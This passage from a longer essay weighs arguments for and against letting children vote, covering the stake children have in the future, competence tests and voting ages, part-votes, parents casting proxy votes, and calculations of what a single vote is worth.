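A child may have a large stake in carbon emissions and not know it, or know it and still vote on other issues. If adults don't vote mainly from self-interest, as Somin's second objection holds, there is little reason to expect children to, and Aaronson's far-sighted bloc may never form.

Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested whether people favor policies that bring benefits while they are still alive. He showed 2,405 British adults pairs of imaginary policies that would save lives, varying the cost, the number of lives and the delay. People of all ages preferred policies with earlier benefits, but they didn't treat their own death as a special cut-off, and the three age groups responded similarly. People aged 20 to 34 were 12 percentage points less likely to choose a policy with benefits in 100 years than one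 with benefits in 65, even though most could expect to be dead in either case. All the groups were willing to wait longer for a policy that saved many more lives.

The old were more far-sighted than Runciman's 2018 remark implied. The participants were all at least 20 and answered questions about saving lives in the abstract, and people might be more selfish about their own pensions. Still, the younger adults were no more patient than the old, so having a longer future didn't seem to make them think further ahead.

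Young people's priorities can also change much faster than their stake in the future. In the United States, the share of young voters likely to put climate or the environment first fell from 29.7 percent in 2023 to 7.7 percent in 2025, according to the Environmental Voter Project's *Gray is the New Green* (2025).

In the formula for the value of an added vote, (2c − 1) × S × f/(2N), the stake S multiplies the competence term, 2c − 1. If a girl's stake is six times as large as another voter's, a good vote does her six times as much good and a bad one six times as much harm. Her long future makes it more important that she votes well, but it isn't evidence that she will.

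Defenders of children's votes reply that nobody asks adults to prove that they understand their stakes. A 40-year-old who has never thought about his pension still has a vote. Runciman and the manifesto both treat the vote as something citizens have because they are citizens, and on that view the objection that children may not understand their stakes fails. The objection does count against Aaronson, because he promised that letting children vote would produce better results.

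### Children will vote later

Opponents often say that denying children the vote does little harm because it is temporary. Every child who lives to 18 gets the vote, while women without it were excluded for life.

Somin and Aaronson both reject the argument that children can be denied the vote because they will get it later. Somin replies that election winners sometimes make decisions that are "difficult or impossible to reverse" by the time a child can vote. Aaronson raises the case of children who die before they reach 18. He also doubts that it is fair to deny people a right because they will one day get to deny it to others. The manifesto points out that the same reasoning would permit a voting age of 40, since everyone who lived long enough would eventually get the vote.

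The harm from having to wait for the vote depends on whether a decision can be reversed. If voters make a mistake today and an eight-year-old can help to undo it at 18, she lives with it for ten of her 75 remaining years, or 29 percent of their value at a 3 percent discount rate. If nobody can undo it, she lives with it for all 75. Carbon dioxide that a power station emits this year will still be warming the planet when she is old, and a country that leaves an international union may not be able to rejoin on the old terms. A later government can raise school spending again, but she will have left school by then, so for her the decision cannot be undone.

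The future argument is therefore strongest for decisions that last. If the next parliament can reverse a tax change, the girl and the old man have similar stakes in it, and she loses little by waiting to vote. If a decision will last beyond the man's lifetime, her stake is much larger than his, and by the time she can vote it may be too late to change it. A general election involves both kinds of decision, but a referendum can be about a single lasting one. Scotland let 16- and 17-year-olds vote on independence in 2014, and the future argument supports that better than it supports votes at 16 in every election.

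### Some vote or a larger vote

According to Premise 4 of the future argument, people with something at stake in a decision have a claim to a say in it. A girl with 75 years left to live and a man with 12 therefore both qualify for a vote. The conclusion does not depend on Premise 3, which compares their stakes, because a girl with only five years left would qualify too.

The comparison matters only if people with a larger stake should have a larger say. The economist Karine Van der Straeten came close to this view when she appeared with Runciman on the Bennett Institute's podcast. She suggested that children should perhaps have "more of a say" than other people, since they will live longer with decisions such as Brexit. Taken literally, this principle would give the girl three or six votes to the man's one, and would take votes away from people as they age. Runciman instead asks for an ordinary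 vote for each child, and uses children's long future to explain why the present balance is unfair.

The weaker claim, that children should have some vote, is hard to limit. When Van der Straeten said that everyone affected by a decision should have a say, the host, Rory Cellan-Jones, pointed out that this would include babies, and she agreed. It would also include foreigners, since one country's emissions warm all the others, but few supporters of children's votes want to enfranchise foreigners. The Cambridge manifesto avoids this problem by giving the vote to citizens of any age, however long they have to live.

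## The argument that children should wait until they can judge

Many people who would refuse a ten-year-old the vote agree that she has a great deal at stake. They object that her vote would help decide other people's taxes, schools and wars as well as her own future. Those other people may have a claim to be governed by people who know what they are doing.

Jason Brennan, who thinks a single vote is worth almost nothing, also states this claim most bluntly. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, compares voters with jurors. He imagines three juries: one ignores the evidence, one convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. In Brennan's view, none of these verdicts binds the defendant, even if he is guilty and most other juries are careful. He argues that when a body can take people's life, liberty or property by force, they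 have a right to have competent people make the decision in a competent way. Governments have that power and voters choose governments, so voters must meet the same requirement.

Brennan treats children as the easy case, since every modern democracy already excludes them as incompetent. He wants to exclude incompetent adults too. Someone who would deny children the vote but give it to every adult has to apply his principle to children but not to adults.

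According to the Cambridge manifesto, the vote comes with citizenship. This answers people who see the vote as a prize for good judgment, but it is a weaker answer to Brennan, who asks what entitles a fellow citizen, competent or not, to any power over him.

### Why the errors have to matter

Anyone who objects that children would vote badly has to reject the claim that a child's mistake does almost no harm, because other people have little reason to complain about a harmless mistake.

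Brennan tries to avoid the difficulty by saying that even the 1/n share of power each person holds in a country with n voters "cries out for justification". But he supports his principle by arguing that careless decisions expose people to undue risk, as when a doctor prescribes whatever drug a witchdoctor finds spelled out in alphabet soup. That patient is in real danger, whereas one careless ballot among a million puts nobody in much danger, and on Brennan's own figures it puts nobody in any. The risk is serious only if many people vote badly, and in his own examples of a bad electorate the majority are ignorant or irrational.

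The objection therefore has to be about children as a group. Weinstock's *What's So Funny about Voting Rights for Children?* reaches a similar point by comparing children with foreigners. Most countries refuse foreigners the vote, however wise they are, because they are not members. Children are already citizens, so the case against letting them vote depends on the harm their votes would do. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld claims that children share the same errors, so the errors add up, though Weinstock doubts that voting differently from adults is an error.

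### Why use age

Defenders of an age limit mostly admit that it shuts out some children who could vote well. They think this wrongs those children, but they think every other way of sorting voters is worse. Cook (2013), in *Against a Minimum Voting Age*, sets out their reasons before arguing against them. Exams invite abuse, as literacy tests in the American South showed. People who fail an exam also learn that the state thinks them unfit, whereas few people feel insulted at being told they are too young. Everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age. And anyone can check a date of birth, while people would keep arguing about who is mature.

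Testing voters would also be expensive. Merry and Schinkel (2016), in *Voting Rights for Older Children and Civic Education*, cite the philosopher David Archard's point that voters would have to resit an exam from time to time. They add that with an age limit, people know exactly when they will qualify.

The philosopher Harry Brighouse argues that an age limit shows no contempt for the children it excludes. In a 2006 post on the blog Crooked Timber, he points out that they will grow into the vote and that a teenager can meanwhile join a party, campaign or write letters. This doesn't show that the wait is harmless, since a child may lose a good deal by waiting even if no one holds her in contempt.

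Another of Brighouse's reasons concerns the child's own good. He thinks a seven-year-old's vote means nothing if nobody expects her to use it well, and that if people do expect it, the expectation harms her carefree childhood in the ways Gheaus described. In *How Should Children Be Heard?*, he argues similarly about children's interests in general, saying that adults should consult children but need not treat what they say as final. The burden would be lighter if voting were optional. In Brazil, most adults have to vote, but 16- and 17-year-olds can choose whether to.

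An exact age still looks arbitrary. If someone is mature enough to vote at 18, she was surely mature enough the day before, and repeating that step 6,000 times implies that a toddler is mature enough too. The philosopher Matthew Clayton answers with a puzzle from Warren Quinn. A man wears a device with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each notch adds a pain too slight to notice, pays him $10,000, and can't be undone. Each step seems worth taking, but at the end he has $10 million and is in agony. He would do better to choose a stopping point beforehand and keep to it. Clayton thinks a country should do the same with the voting age, because each one-day reduction would let some competent children vote with no visible harm, but all the reductions together would make the country's decisions worse.

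Cook objects that the puzzle needs measurable quantities, such as dollars and notches, and nobody can measure political maturity. This seems too strict, since drivers benefit from a fixed time for switching on their headlights even though nobody can say at which minute dusk becomes night. But Clayton's argument only shows that there should be a line, and it would support a voting age of 12 as readily as one of 18.

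### Which age

Chan and Clayton (2006), in *Should the voting age be lowered to sixteen?*, argue against lowering it. They reject several arguments from both sides and base their case on political maturity, by which they mean knowledge of politics, interest in it and stable preferences. Using large British surveys, they find young people markedly less mature than older people. Peto (2018), in *Why the voting age should be lowered to 16*, replies that excluding 16-year-olds from politics produces these results.

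In *What Should the Voting Age Be?*, the philosopher Nelkin defends a voting age of 16 but sets a harder test than many of its supporters, who usually rely on evidence that 16-year-olds reason as well as adults. Nelkin thinks a voter also needs enough self-control to act on her reasons, and compares two legal tests of insanity. The M'Naghten rule excuses a defendant only if he didn't know what he was doing or didn't know it was wrong. The American Model Penal Code also excuses one who knew but could not control himself. If voting requires both reasoning and self-control, the evidence is less favorable to teenagers, because impulsiveness and the influence of friends keep changing into young adulthood.

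Nelkin still concludes that, on present evidence, the age of 16 is a good proxy for the whole set of abilities. One reason to agree is that voters have weeks to think and choose in private, so a boy who would drive too fast to impress his friends may vote sensibly.

Others who use competence as the test choose very different ages. Hart and Atkins, in *American Sixteen- and Seventeen-Year-Olds Are Ready to Vote*, also choose 16 and say the evidence favors excluding anyone younger, while Merry and Schinkel would accept an age between 14 and 16. According to Munn, in *The Trap of Incrementalism in the Political Inclusion of Children*, Lachlan Umbers would start at about 12, and Claudio López-Guerra thinks a normal ten-year-old can understand what it is to elect a representative. They disagree partly about children and partly about how much competence a voter needs, and surveys of teenagers can't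 settle the second question.

### A standard that adults could pass

Under Weinstock's proposed "principle of minimal realism", we can't deny people the vote for failing a standard that suits only an ideal democracy. A 12-year-old might vote for the candidate she finds most likeable, but plenty of adults do the same, and parties choose candidates with that in mind. We also don't deny people legal rights because they can't understand the law. We provide lawyers, and Weinstock thinks parties already do something similar for voters when they reduce hundreds of policies to a short platform.

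His principle also changes how to read the survey evidence. Chan and Clayton compare young people with older people, and Merry and Schinkel reply that averages don't show who falls below a minimum. If the minimum score for voting were 40, and adults averaged 60 and 16-year-olds 55, most 16-year-olds might still qualify despite the gap. Merry and Schinkel take their minimum from Archard, who requires only that voters can tell parties and policies apart and choose between them on relevant grounds.

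Minimal realism is an objection to people who want a demanding standard for children and none for anyone else, but not to Brennan, who is willing to take the vote from adults who fall short. It also doesn't show that a five-year-old would meet even Archard's standard. Weinstock accepts that below some age it may be impossible to make up for what children lack, but he doesn't specify that age.

In a 2012 article that Munn summarizes, the philosopher Joanne Lau argues that any test of capacity that disenfranchised children would, if applied evenly, also disenfranchise old people in cognitive decline. Since we won't take the vote from them, she concludes, we should let children vote.

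This is too quick as a comparison of whole age groups. An age limit of five excludes hardly anyone who could vote competently, but an upper limit of 80 would exclude a great many. Losing a vote after using it for sixty years is also more of an insult than having to wait for one, and growing older won't bring it back. Lau's question is harder to answer about individuals. A woman with severe dementia may keep her vote while a 17-year-old who reads a newspaper every day has none, and competence can't explain the difference. The defender of an age limit has to say that testing the old would be degrading and open to abuse. That may be right, but it would mean that the woman keeps her vote because of the dangers of testing.

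Lau and Munn also compare voting with crime. England holds children criminally responsible at ten and Italy at 14. They ask why a boy who understands what he is doing well enough for a court to punish him can't understand a ballot. It's easier to know that theft is wrong than to judge a tax plan, but adults don't have to be able to judge tax plans to vote. When a federal court in Maine decided which people with severe mental impairments could vote, it excluded only those unable to understand "the nature and effect of voting" well enough to make a choice. The comparison with crime isn't perfect, since courts usually treat young offenders more gently because of their age.

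Weinstock's last reply is that society causes part of children's ignorance. Schools have little reason to prepare a 12-year-old for an election six years away, and parties and newspapers have little reason to address her. If she could vote, all of them might try harder. This extends Peto's point about 16-year-olds to much younger children, and it becomes less convincing the younger they are. Teaching can give a ten-year-old facts about the parties, but it can't do much for a four-year-old who doesn't yet know what a government is.

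### One seventh of a vote at 12

Rehfeld (2011), in *The Child as Democratic Citizen*, accepts that children lack the maturity for full political rights, but thinks they can acquire it only by taking part in politics. He would therefore give 12-year-olds one seventh of a vote and add a seventh each year until they had a full vote at 18. The steps are smaller than in California's failed scheme and start two years earlier.

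Weinstock doubts that a 12-year-old has only a seventh of the political skill of a typical adult, though he has no data either way. He adds that if votes should grow with people's faculties, they should also shrink as those faculties fade. He suspects that most people would reject that, because they see an equal vote as a mark of equal standing. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, and Weinstock sees no principled way to accept part-votes for children while rejecting Mill's plan for adults.

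He also thinks part-votes would be poor training. Canada had about 400,000 twelve-year-olds in 2019, and at a seventh of a vote each they would have some 57,000 votes, too few for parties or schools to bother with. But parties are unlikely to consider one birth year by itself. If all the birth years are the same size, Canadians aged 12 to 17 would together have 1.2 million votes, or about 4 percent of the total. That is half as many as they would have with full votes, but still enough to attract some attention.

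A part-vote changes the value of a child's vote in the same way as a bigger electorate does. A weight of one seventh divides the vote's harm or benefit by seven, but it can't turn harm into benefit. A part-vote makes most sense as a hedge for people who don't know whether 12-year-olds choose better than chance.

### A form instead of a birthday

Cook would abolish the age limit and ask anyone who wants to vote to register in person and in private. They would fill in a form with their name, address and date of birth, and sign it to accept the rules of the ballot. Filling in the form would show that they can read and write, and coming alone by choice would show some independence. He prefers this to a test of maturity because reasonable people disagree about what maturity is, while literacy is easy to check.

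Cook thinks the test would hurt few feelings because most people who failed it wouldn't know they had. He compares it to a job advertisement printed only in the language the job requires. He admits that some children would notice, such as a seven-year-old whose classmates had all registered, but replies that an age limit of 18 excludes far more people who understand what they are missing.

The test would also exclude some adults who now vote. Weinstock cites studies that put illiteracy in his own province, Quebec, as high as 19 percent. Cook says a literacy test is acceptable only where everyone has had a fair chance to learn to read. Weinstock replies that no present democracy meets that condition, so Cook must either drop the test or ask more of voters than real democracies do. Merry and Schinkel object to the test's other half, because a child who goes into a booth alone may still vote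 exactly as her father told her to.

For someone who shares Brennan's worry, Cook's test is much too easy. Most eight-year-olds could probably pass it, and being able to write an address is almost no evidence of being able to choose a government. Cook replies that voters only have to do better than choosing at random, and he cites a theorem by Condorcet to argue that children's mistakes would then do no damage. But he also wants children to vote in real elections because school councils are too unreal to teach them much. His argument therefore needs children's votes to be real enough to learn from but too weak to do harm. López-Guerra has also questioned whether the average voter would still do better than chance once minimally literate children joined the electorate.

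## The argument that adults should cast children's votes for them

Parents choose a young child's school, doctor and religion because she can't choose them herself. Supporters of proxy voting think parents should cast her vote for the same reason. They accept that a child has a great deal at stake in an election and that she would vote badly. In the formula for the value of an added vote, the stake S would still be the child's, but the competence c would be her parent's. If her father picks the better candidate for her six times in ten, the vote benefits her on average, even if she would have chosen no better than a coin flip.

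Demeny made his 1986 proposal in an article on how countries with few births might encourage more. According to the Canadian economist Corak (2012), in *How to give children the vote*, Demeny suggested giving each parent an extra half vote for each child. Corak would give the whole vote to the mother, or to whichever parent has custody, because Canada and other countries already pay money meant for children directly to mothers. If a mother and father back opposing candidates, the two half votes for their daughter cancel out under Demeny's proposal, while under Corak's her whole vote goes to her mother's candidate.

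### How parents would vote

Kleinfeld and Sachs prefer to split a child's vote equally between two parents. A parent would register in advance as a child's proxy and get a ballot marked with the number of people it represents. A single mother of one child would cast two votes, and two parents of one child would cast one and a half each. A woman who has sole custody of one child and shares three others with her husband would cast three and a half. Parents could also ask for separate ballots, so a mother could vote one way for herself and another way for her son, or let him tell her what to mark. Any state could adopt the system by changing its election law.

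The proxy would have to be eligible to vote herself. An immigrant without citizenship couldn't cast her American-born daughter's vote, and an orphanage couldn't cast the votes of the children in its care. Kleinfeld and Sachs would also let court-appointed guardians vote on behalf of adults who are too mentally impaired to vote.

The argument bases the child's claim to a vote on her citizenship. A man who falls into a coma can't vote but is still a citizen, and proponents think a child is in the same position. They also imagine a software fault that deletes the ballot of everyone whose Social Security number ends in four. The fault would affect about a tenth of voters at random and probably change no result, yet those voters would have a right to have it repaired. On this view, a vote can be worth having even if it is very unlikely to decide an election.

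Kleinfeld and Sachs also expect parents' extra votes to change policy. Their main example is the Covid pandemic, when American schools stayed closed after bars and restaurants had reopened, even when it was clear that the closures were harming children. They argue that a governor deciding about schools had more to fear from other adults than from parents, because out of every 100 citizens, 23 are children, 19 are parents who live with them and 58 are other adults.

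Suppose everyone votes and all the parents want the schools to open. At present they have 19 votes out of 77 and need 20 more from other adults to win. With their children's votes they would have 42 out of 100 and need nine more.

Parents never all agree, of course. Let p be the share of parents who favor a policy and q the share of other adults who do. If parents of large families think like parents of small ones, the children's votes change total support for the policy by

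(42p + 58q)/100 − (19p + 58q)/77 ≈ 0.17 × (p − q)

If 60 percent of parents and 50 percent of other adults want the schools open, letting parents cast their children's votes raises support from 52.5 to 54.2 percent. That could decide only a close vote. If parents and other adults are equally likely to want the schools open, the extra votes don't change the percentages.

Fishkin argues that this was roughly the case with school closures. He describes parents as divided, with white parents mostly wanting schools to reopen quickly and Black and Hispanic parents mostly wanting lessons to stay remote. He cites a national survey by Farris and Silber Mohamed that found "virtually no difference" between parents and other adults on reopening. If he is right, parents' extra votes would probably not have opened the schools. They would make more difference on an issue such as the American tariffs on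 baby formula, which Kleinfeld and Sachs also mention, because those tariffs cost parents money whatever their politics and most other adults never notice them.

### A vote for the child or a reward for the parent

In 2021 J. D. Vance, now the U.S. vice president, also argued for giving parents more votes, but his reason was that they have a greater stake in the country than people without children. Fishkin groups this argument with John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes, because both favor some voters on the assumption that they will choose better. Kleinfeld and Sachs say they reject that reasoning and that the extra vote belongs to the child.

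The two reasons lead to different rules. A father whose children have all grown up still has the same family stake in the country's future, so on Vance's reasoning he should keep his extra power. Kleinfeld and Sachs would return him to one vote, since his children can now vote. They would give a second vote to a childless woman who is the legal guardian of her brain-damaged brother, but she has no claim to one on Vance's reasoning.

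Because the vote is the child's, Kleinfeld and Sachs have to show that parents would use it for her benefit. They ask only that parents do better for their own children than strangers do, since adults who have never met a child already share the power that her presence brings to their state or district. Parents aren't medical experts either, but we let them decide about a child's operation because nobody else is likely to care as much about getting it right.

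Andrew Rehfeld, who would give 12-year-olds a seventh of a vote, expects parents' extra votes to win benefits mainly for people aged 30 to 50 and do little for children. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that if parents are that selfish, other adults must be too, and those adults already hold the children's share of power. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks proxy voting would make children worse off, but it isn't evidence that parents would use the votes for their children.

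### Other people who could hold the vote

Adults other than parents could also cast children's votes. The law professor Stephanopoulos, in *Give Young Adults the Vote*, agrees with Kleinfeld and Sachs that leaving children out distorts policy, but he would give children's votes to adults aged 18 to 29. He thinks governments should do what their people want, and surveys suggest that teenagers' political views are closer to those of young adults than to those of their own parents.

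In each small census area, he would have officials divide the number of children too young to vote by the number of eligible voters aged 18 to 29, and give each of those young adults that many extra votes. He estimates that an average American area has 328 children and 192 young adults, so each young adult would get about 1.7 extra votes and cast about 2.7 in all.

Having young adults cast children's votes would be simpler than parent voting, because nobody would have to work out who votes for an orphan, a foster child or a child whose parents live in different states. But it would give people very unequal power. In a suburb with 300 children and 50 young adults, each young adult would have seven votes, and would lose six of them at 30.

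Stephanopoulos also doubts that knowing their children well would help parents vote on their behalf. A mother knows how her son learns and what frightens him, which helps her choose a school but not judge whether a national health insurance scheme would be good for him in thirty years. Stephanopoulos thinks people's interests are so hard to establish that an electoral system should aim to reflect their preferences, which pollsters can measure.

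Choosing proxies by matching their political preferences to the child's works better for a 16-year-old than for a baby, who has none to measure. Stephanopoulos assumes that young children will come to think like today's young adults, because their older siblings did. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *What Is Voting For?*, reply that a vote is a judgment about what is best now, not a forecast of what someone will later prefer. They ask whether we would move the children's votes to flute players if, in ten years, flute players matched teenagers' opinions better. They also point out that pollsters rarely cover school board elections, which may matter most to children. A 30-year-old might also have a constitutional case against giving the votes to younger adults, since the Twenty-Sixth Amendment forbids states to abridge an adult's vote because of age.

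In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Harry Brighouse, who defends an age limit, and the economist Marc Fleurbaey start from the principle that everybody's interests should be represented in proportion to their stakes. People who are partly competent would get part of their share of power, and trustees would hold the rest. The right trustee is whoever is most likely to take proper account of the person's interests, and this may be a different person for medical decisions than for politics. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think parents are good judges of their child's short-term interests but have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. On the main political issues, therefore, they would spread the children's representation equally over the whole electorate.

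Here is how the three schemes would work in an area with 150 children, 100 adults under 30, 120 parents who are all 30 or older, and 280 other adults, if everyone who can vote does so.

| Who holds the children's votes | Votes of adults under 30 | Votes of parents | Votes of other adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as now | 100 | 120 | 280 | 500 |
| Their parents | 100 | 270 | 280 | 650 |
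| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 250 | 120 | 280 | 650 |
| All adults equally | 130 | 156 | 364 | 650 |

Parent voting raises the parents' share of the vote from 24 to 42 percent, and Stephanopoulos's plan raises the young adults' share from 20 to 38 percent. Spreading children's votes equally among all adults gives each adult 1.3 votes, and multiplying everyone's vote by the same number can't change who wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's answer therefore leaves elections as they are and depends on adults keeping children in mind when they vote. Kleinfeld and Sachs describe the present system in almost the same way, as proxy voting by strangers, and consider it unjust.

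### Whether anyone can cast another person's vote

Fishkin thinks all these schemes misunderstand voting. It makes sense for a father to decide whether his daughter has her tonsils out, because the decision is about her and he knows her best. But a vote only has an effect when it is added to everybody else's, and the result binds the whole community. Fishkin thinks every voter, with or without children, has a duty to choose what is best for everyone, including people who can't vote. Knowing one child well doesn't entitle anybody to a larger say over the neighbors' taxes. Under parent voting, a single parent of five would cast six votes and a married parent of two would cast two. He asks whether the single parent really has three times as much insight into public policy.

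Fishkin also thinks proxy voting would wrong teenagers who disagree with their parents. A 17-year-old might spend the autumn campaigning for a candidate her father detests. She has no vote under present law, but under parent voting her father could cast her vote against that candidate. Fishkin compares this to ventriloquism. He says that a vote belongs to one citizen, who cannot transfer it even to a relative, although an adult can let someone else make her medical or financial decisions.

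That last claim isn't true of every democracy, because a British voter who can't get to the polling station can appoint someone to vote for her. But she chooses her proxy and can tell him whom to vote for, while a child would do neither.

Kleinfeld and Sachs partly address the case of the teenager by suggesting that her parents could ask for a separate ballot and mark it as she wishes. The parents would still decide, so this helps only children whose parents are willing to cast a vote they disagree with.

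Fishkin would instead lower the voting age to 14. The teenagers most likely to disagree with their parents would then cast their own votes, and high schools would have a reason to hold debates between candidates. In the area in the table, if the children are spread evenly over the eighteen birth years, 33 of them would gain a vote. The other 117 would still have none, and Fishkin would leave them to the care of the whole community, as now.

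### Kleinfeld and Sachs's reply

Kleinfeld and Sachs think Fishkin trusts voters too much. He accepts that other people's public spirit failed to protect women, Black Americans and the poor when they couldn't vote, so they ask why he expects it to protect children. Even kind voters may not know the needs of a group they don't belong to. This is their strongest point against him, and it counts equally against Brighouse and Fleurbaey.

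They also deny that a voter has to choose between her own interests and the common good. Voters argue about what is just, and they also decide whether firefighters or police officers get a raise. People can have a moral interest too, since it is bad for someone to live in a society that does wrong in her name.

Kleinfeld and Sachs then turn to what they call perhaps their hardest question. A three-year-old has no opinion about a war, so a mother who votes against it once for herself and once for her daughter seems to have counted her own opinion twice. They reply that parents define their children's interests as well as report them. When a parent sues a school district for assigning pupils by race, the law treats the claim as the child's, even if the child finds the case embarrassing and wants it to stop. The same is true of a religious upbringing. A child can't decide what it means to raise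 her well, so someone else has to.

These examples don't quite settle the matter. A parent can bring a lawsuit, but a judge decides it, and a religious upbringing mainly affects the child who receives it. No judge reviews a vote, and its effects fall on everyone. Kleinfeld and Sachs can answer that this is true of all votes, and that all five people in a family of five have to live with the results. But they also doubt that many parents would choose different candidates for themselves and for their children, so a single mother of three would usually cast four votes for her own choice. Fishkin would count this as one citizen with four votes. Kleinfeld and Sachs need to count it as four citizens with one vote each, which means accepting that a child is owed a share of power even when her mother's opinions entirely determine how it is used.

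They oppose a voting age of 14. If 14-year-olds vote as well as older people, they argue, Fishkin's reasoning should lead him to support a voting age of 13. They add that teenagers have little in common with infants and may not vote with them in mind. Finally, they fear that parties would use targeted advertising, paid influencers and pressure on teachers to win the votes of eighth graders. The same fear would apply, less strongly, to a voting age of 16. Parent voting largely avoids the problem because parties would still have to persuade the parents.

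### Models and experiments

*Changing Demography by Changing Democracy* (Boffa, Reggiani and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic voting model to study how proxy votes would affect public spending. Candidates in the model can't be sure how any one person will vote, so they design their policies to appeal more to groups that are larger or easier to win over. Citizens divide a budget between a public good that benefits people now and an investment that makes newborn children more productive later. Parents and non-parents disagree about the division, and people decide how many children to have.

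When parents also vote for their children, births rise, and so does spending on the future, such as on universal child care. The researchers explain that the extra votes act as a commitment to future spending. A couple thinking about having a child can expect later governments to keep paying for child care, since the parents who want it will have the votes to defend it. Under some conditions, even people without children end up better off in the long run because the workforce is more productive.

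Other assumptions give a less favorable result. In *Fertility and Welfare Under Demeny Voting*, Grechyna and Vaithianathan (2026) focus on pensions, which today's workers pay for. They find that proxy votes can benefit everyone in a country with a low birth rate and make people worse off in a country with a high one. The effect depends on the number of workers per pensioner, which determines whether there is too much or too little money for pensions. Demeny was writing about countries with low birth rates, where his proposal does best.

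Models like these assume that parents would use the votes to support spending on the future. Stephanopoulos cites an experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, published in 2020, that tested this assumption. The researchers gave money to parents, some with children under the voting age and some without. The parents then voted on how much of the total to give to charities for education and the environment, either with one vote each or with extra votes for their children. Parents of underage children voted to give less when they had the extra votes, and the group as a whole gave less too.

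Stephanopoulos reports the direction of this effect but not its size. He suggests that parents are too old to have a long horizon themselves, or too busy with immediate needs such as diapers and bills. Another possible explanation is that participants kept any money that didn't go to charity, and a parent told to vote for a child may think the child would benefit more from money at home than from a donation. Real elections rarely offer that choice so directly, though a vote on taxes comes close. Either way, the experiment is a reason not to assume that someone who votes for a child will vote for the distant future.

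He also cites interviews by Stephan Wolf and colleagues, who found that parents thought more about the short term than childless people did. Wolf and his colleagues still support proxy votes for children.

People's opinions of the scheme depend heavily on whether they would gain from it. In one survey, about 30 percent of people who just qualified for a proxy vote opposed the idea, compared with 60 percent of those who just missed out. This makes such a law harder to pass, because most adults would miss out.

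## Whether a rule for millions can be judged by the value of one vote

Letting children vote for themselves, rather than by proxy, raises the question of how badly they would vote. According to the one-vote argument, this hardly matters. In the million-voter example, a 14-year-old who picked the wrong candidate lost less than a tenth of a cent on average. But that figure counts only her own loss, and only from her own ballot.

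### Everyone else's loss

Suppose electing the worse of the two candidates would cost each of a million people $100, or $100 million in all. If candidate A is forecast to get 51 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, an added vote has a 1 in 114,000 chance of changing the winner. An added vote for the worse candidate therefore costs society about $880 on average, which is a million times the girl's own average loss because a million people bear it.

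A bigger electorate doesn't make the mistake any cheaper. Let b be the average loss per person if the worse candidate wins, and suppose that everyone affected votes. The chance that an added vote changes the winner is f/(2N), where f is the height of the forecast curve at one half, and the total loss is b × N. The expected cost of a wrong vote is

b × N × f/(2N) = b × f/2

and N has dropped out. With fifty million voters and the same forecast, the answer is still $880. Premise 3 of the one-vote argument fails here, because the chance of deciding the election is tiny but the number of people a bad result would hurt is just as large.

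A wrong vote is cheap only when the forecast leaves little doubt about the winner:

| Forecast share for A | Standard deviation | Chance that an added vote changes the winner | Average cost of a wrong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 |
| 51% | 2 points | 1 in 114,000 | $880 |
| 55% | 2 points | 1 in 2.3 million | $44 |
| 55% | 1 point | 1 in 13 billion | less than a cent |

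These are the costs of a vote that is certainly wrong, and a child may well vote rightly. Let q be the chance that she picks the candidate who is better for the million people as a whole. Her vote is then worth, on average,

(2q − 1) × b × f/2

In the 51 percent race, the vote of a child who is right 60 percent of the time is worth $176 to society. The vote of one who is right 45 percent of the time does $88 of harm, and the vote of one who tosses a coin does neither good nor harm. This chance of being right, q, can differ from the girl's ability to serve her own aims. She may know which candidate would keep her free bus pass, even if the passes cost taxpayers more than they are worth to pupils.

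### The same sum as a reason to vote

Philosophers mostly use this multiplication to show that voting is worth the trouble. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal, used an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans. He concluded that a citizen who cares about everyone has reason to vote if the better candidate would bring the average American a benefit more than half as great as the burden of voting. In 2007 Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan generalized the point. The chance of deciding a close election falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, and the good at stake rises in proportion to the number of people, so the reason to vote doesn't weaken as a country grows.

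Barnett's version, in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, has two conditions. Electing the better candidate must benefit the average citizen by more than twice the cost of voting, and the chance of casting a decisive vote must be at least one divided by the number of citizens. His lower bound on that chance meets the second condition whenever the underdog has at least a 10 percent chance of winning. If $100 per citizen is at stake in such a race, a wrong vote costs society at least $50. The $100 figure is a modest guess. Barnett notes that the American government collects about $10,000 per citizen in tax each year, so a candidate who would spend it 5 percent better is worth $500 to each of them. He allows that some elections have almost nothing at stake overall, for instance when one candidate would help rural voters as much as the other would help urban ones.

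Adults who think their own votes are worth casting for the public good therefore can't easily say that a child's bad vote is harmless, because if an informed vote is worth $880 to other people, a misinformed one costs them $880.

Parfit wrote his letter against the idea that a chance as small as 1 in 114,000 should be ignored. It may be silly, he says, to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should worry about the same chance of killing a million. He also separates tiny chances from tiny effects. Each person in the example runs a 1 in 114,000 risk of losing $100. This averages less than a tenth of a cent each, or $880 across a million people, but anyone who did lose money would lose the full $100, so the risk can't be dismissed on the grounds that nobody would notice the loss.

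Other critics accept multiplying the chance of casting the deciding vote by what is at stake, but dispute the estimates of that chance. The blog post *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out that in a safe American state an upset may be far less likely than in Barnett's examples, and that the state's electoral votes may not be needed. Gelman and his colleagues estimated the value of a vote in the 2008 election, assuming $100 was at stake for each of 300 million people. An added vote was worth about $250 on average, but only about three cents in the District of Columbia, even on the more generous of their two probability curves.

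Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, dispute the assumption that the forecast has a single peak. They imagine a guru whose followers make up 4 percent of voters. If he backs the leading candidate, she gets 52 percent, and if he changes his mind, she gets 48, so a result near 50 is less likely than either. A late terrorist attack could also produce a two-peaked forecast, as could a group of voters whom pollsters either reach or miss altogether. One explanation for the polling errors of 2016 is that some polls included too few white voters without college degrees.

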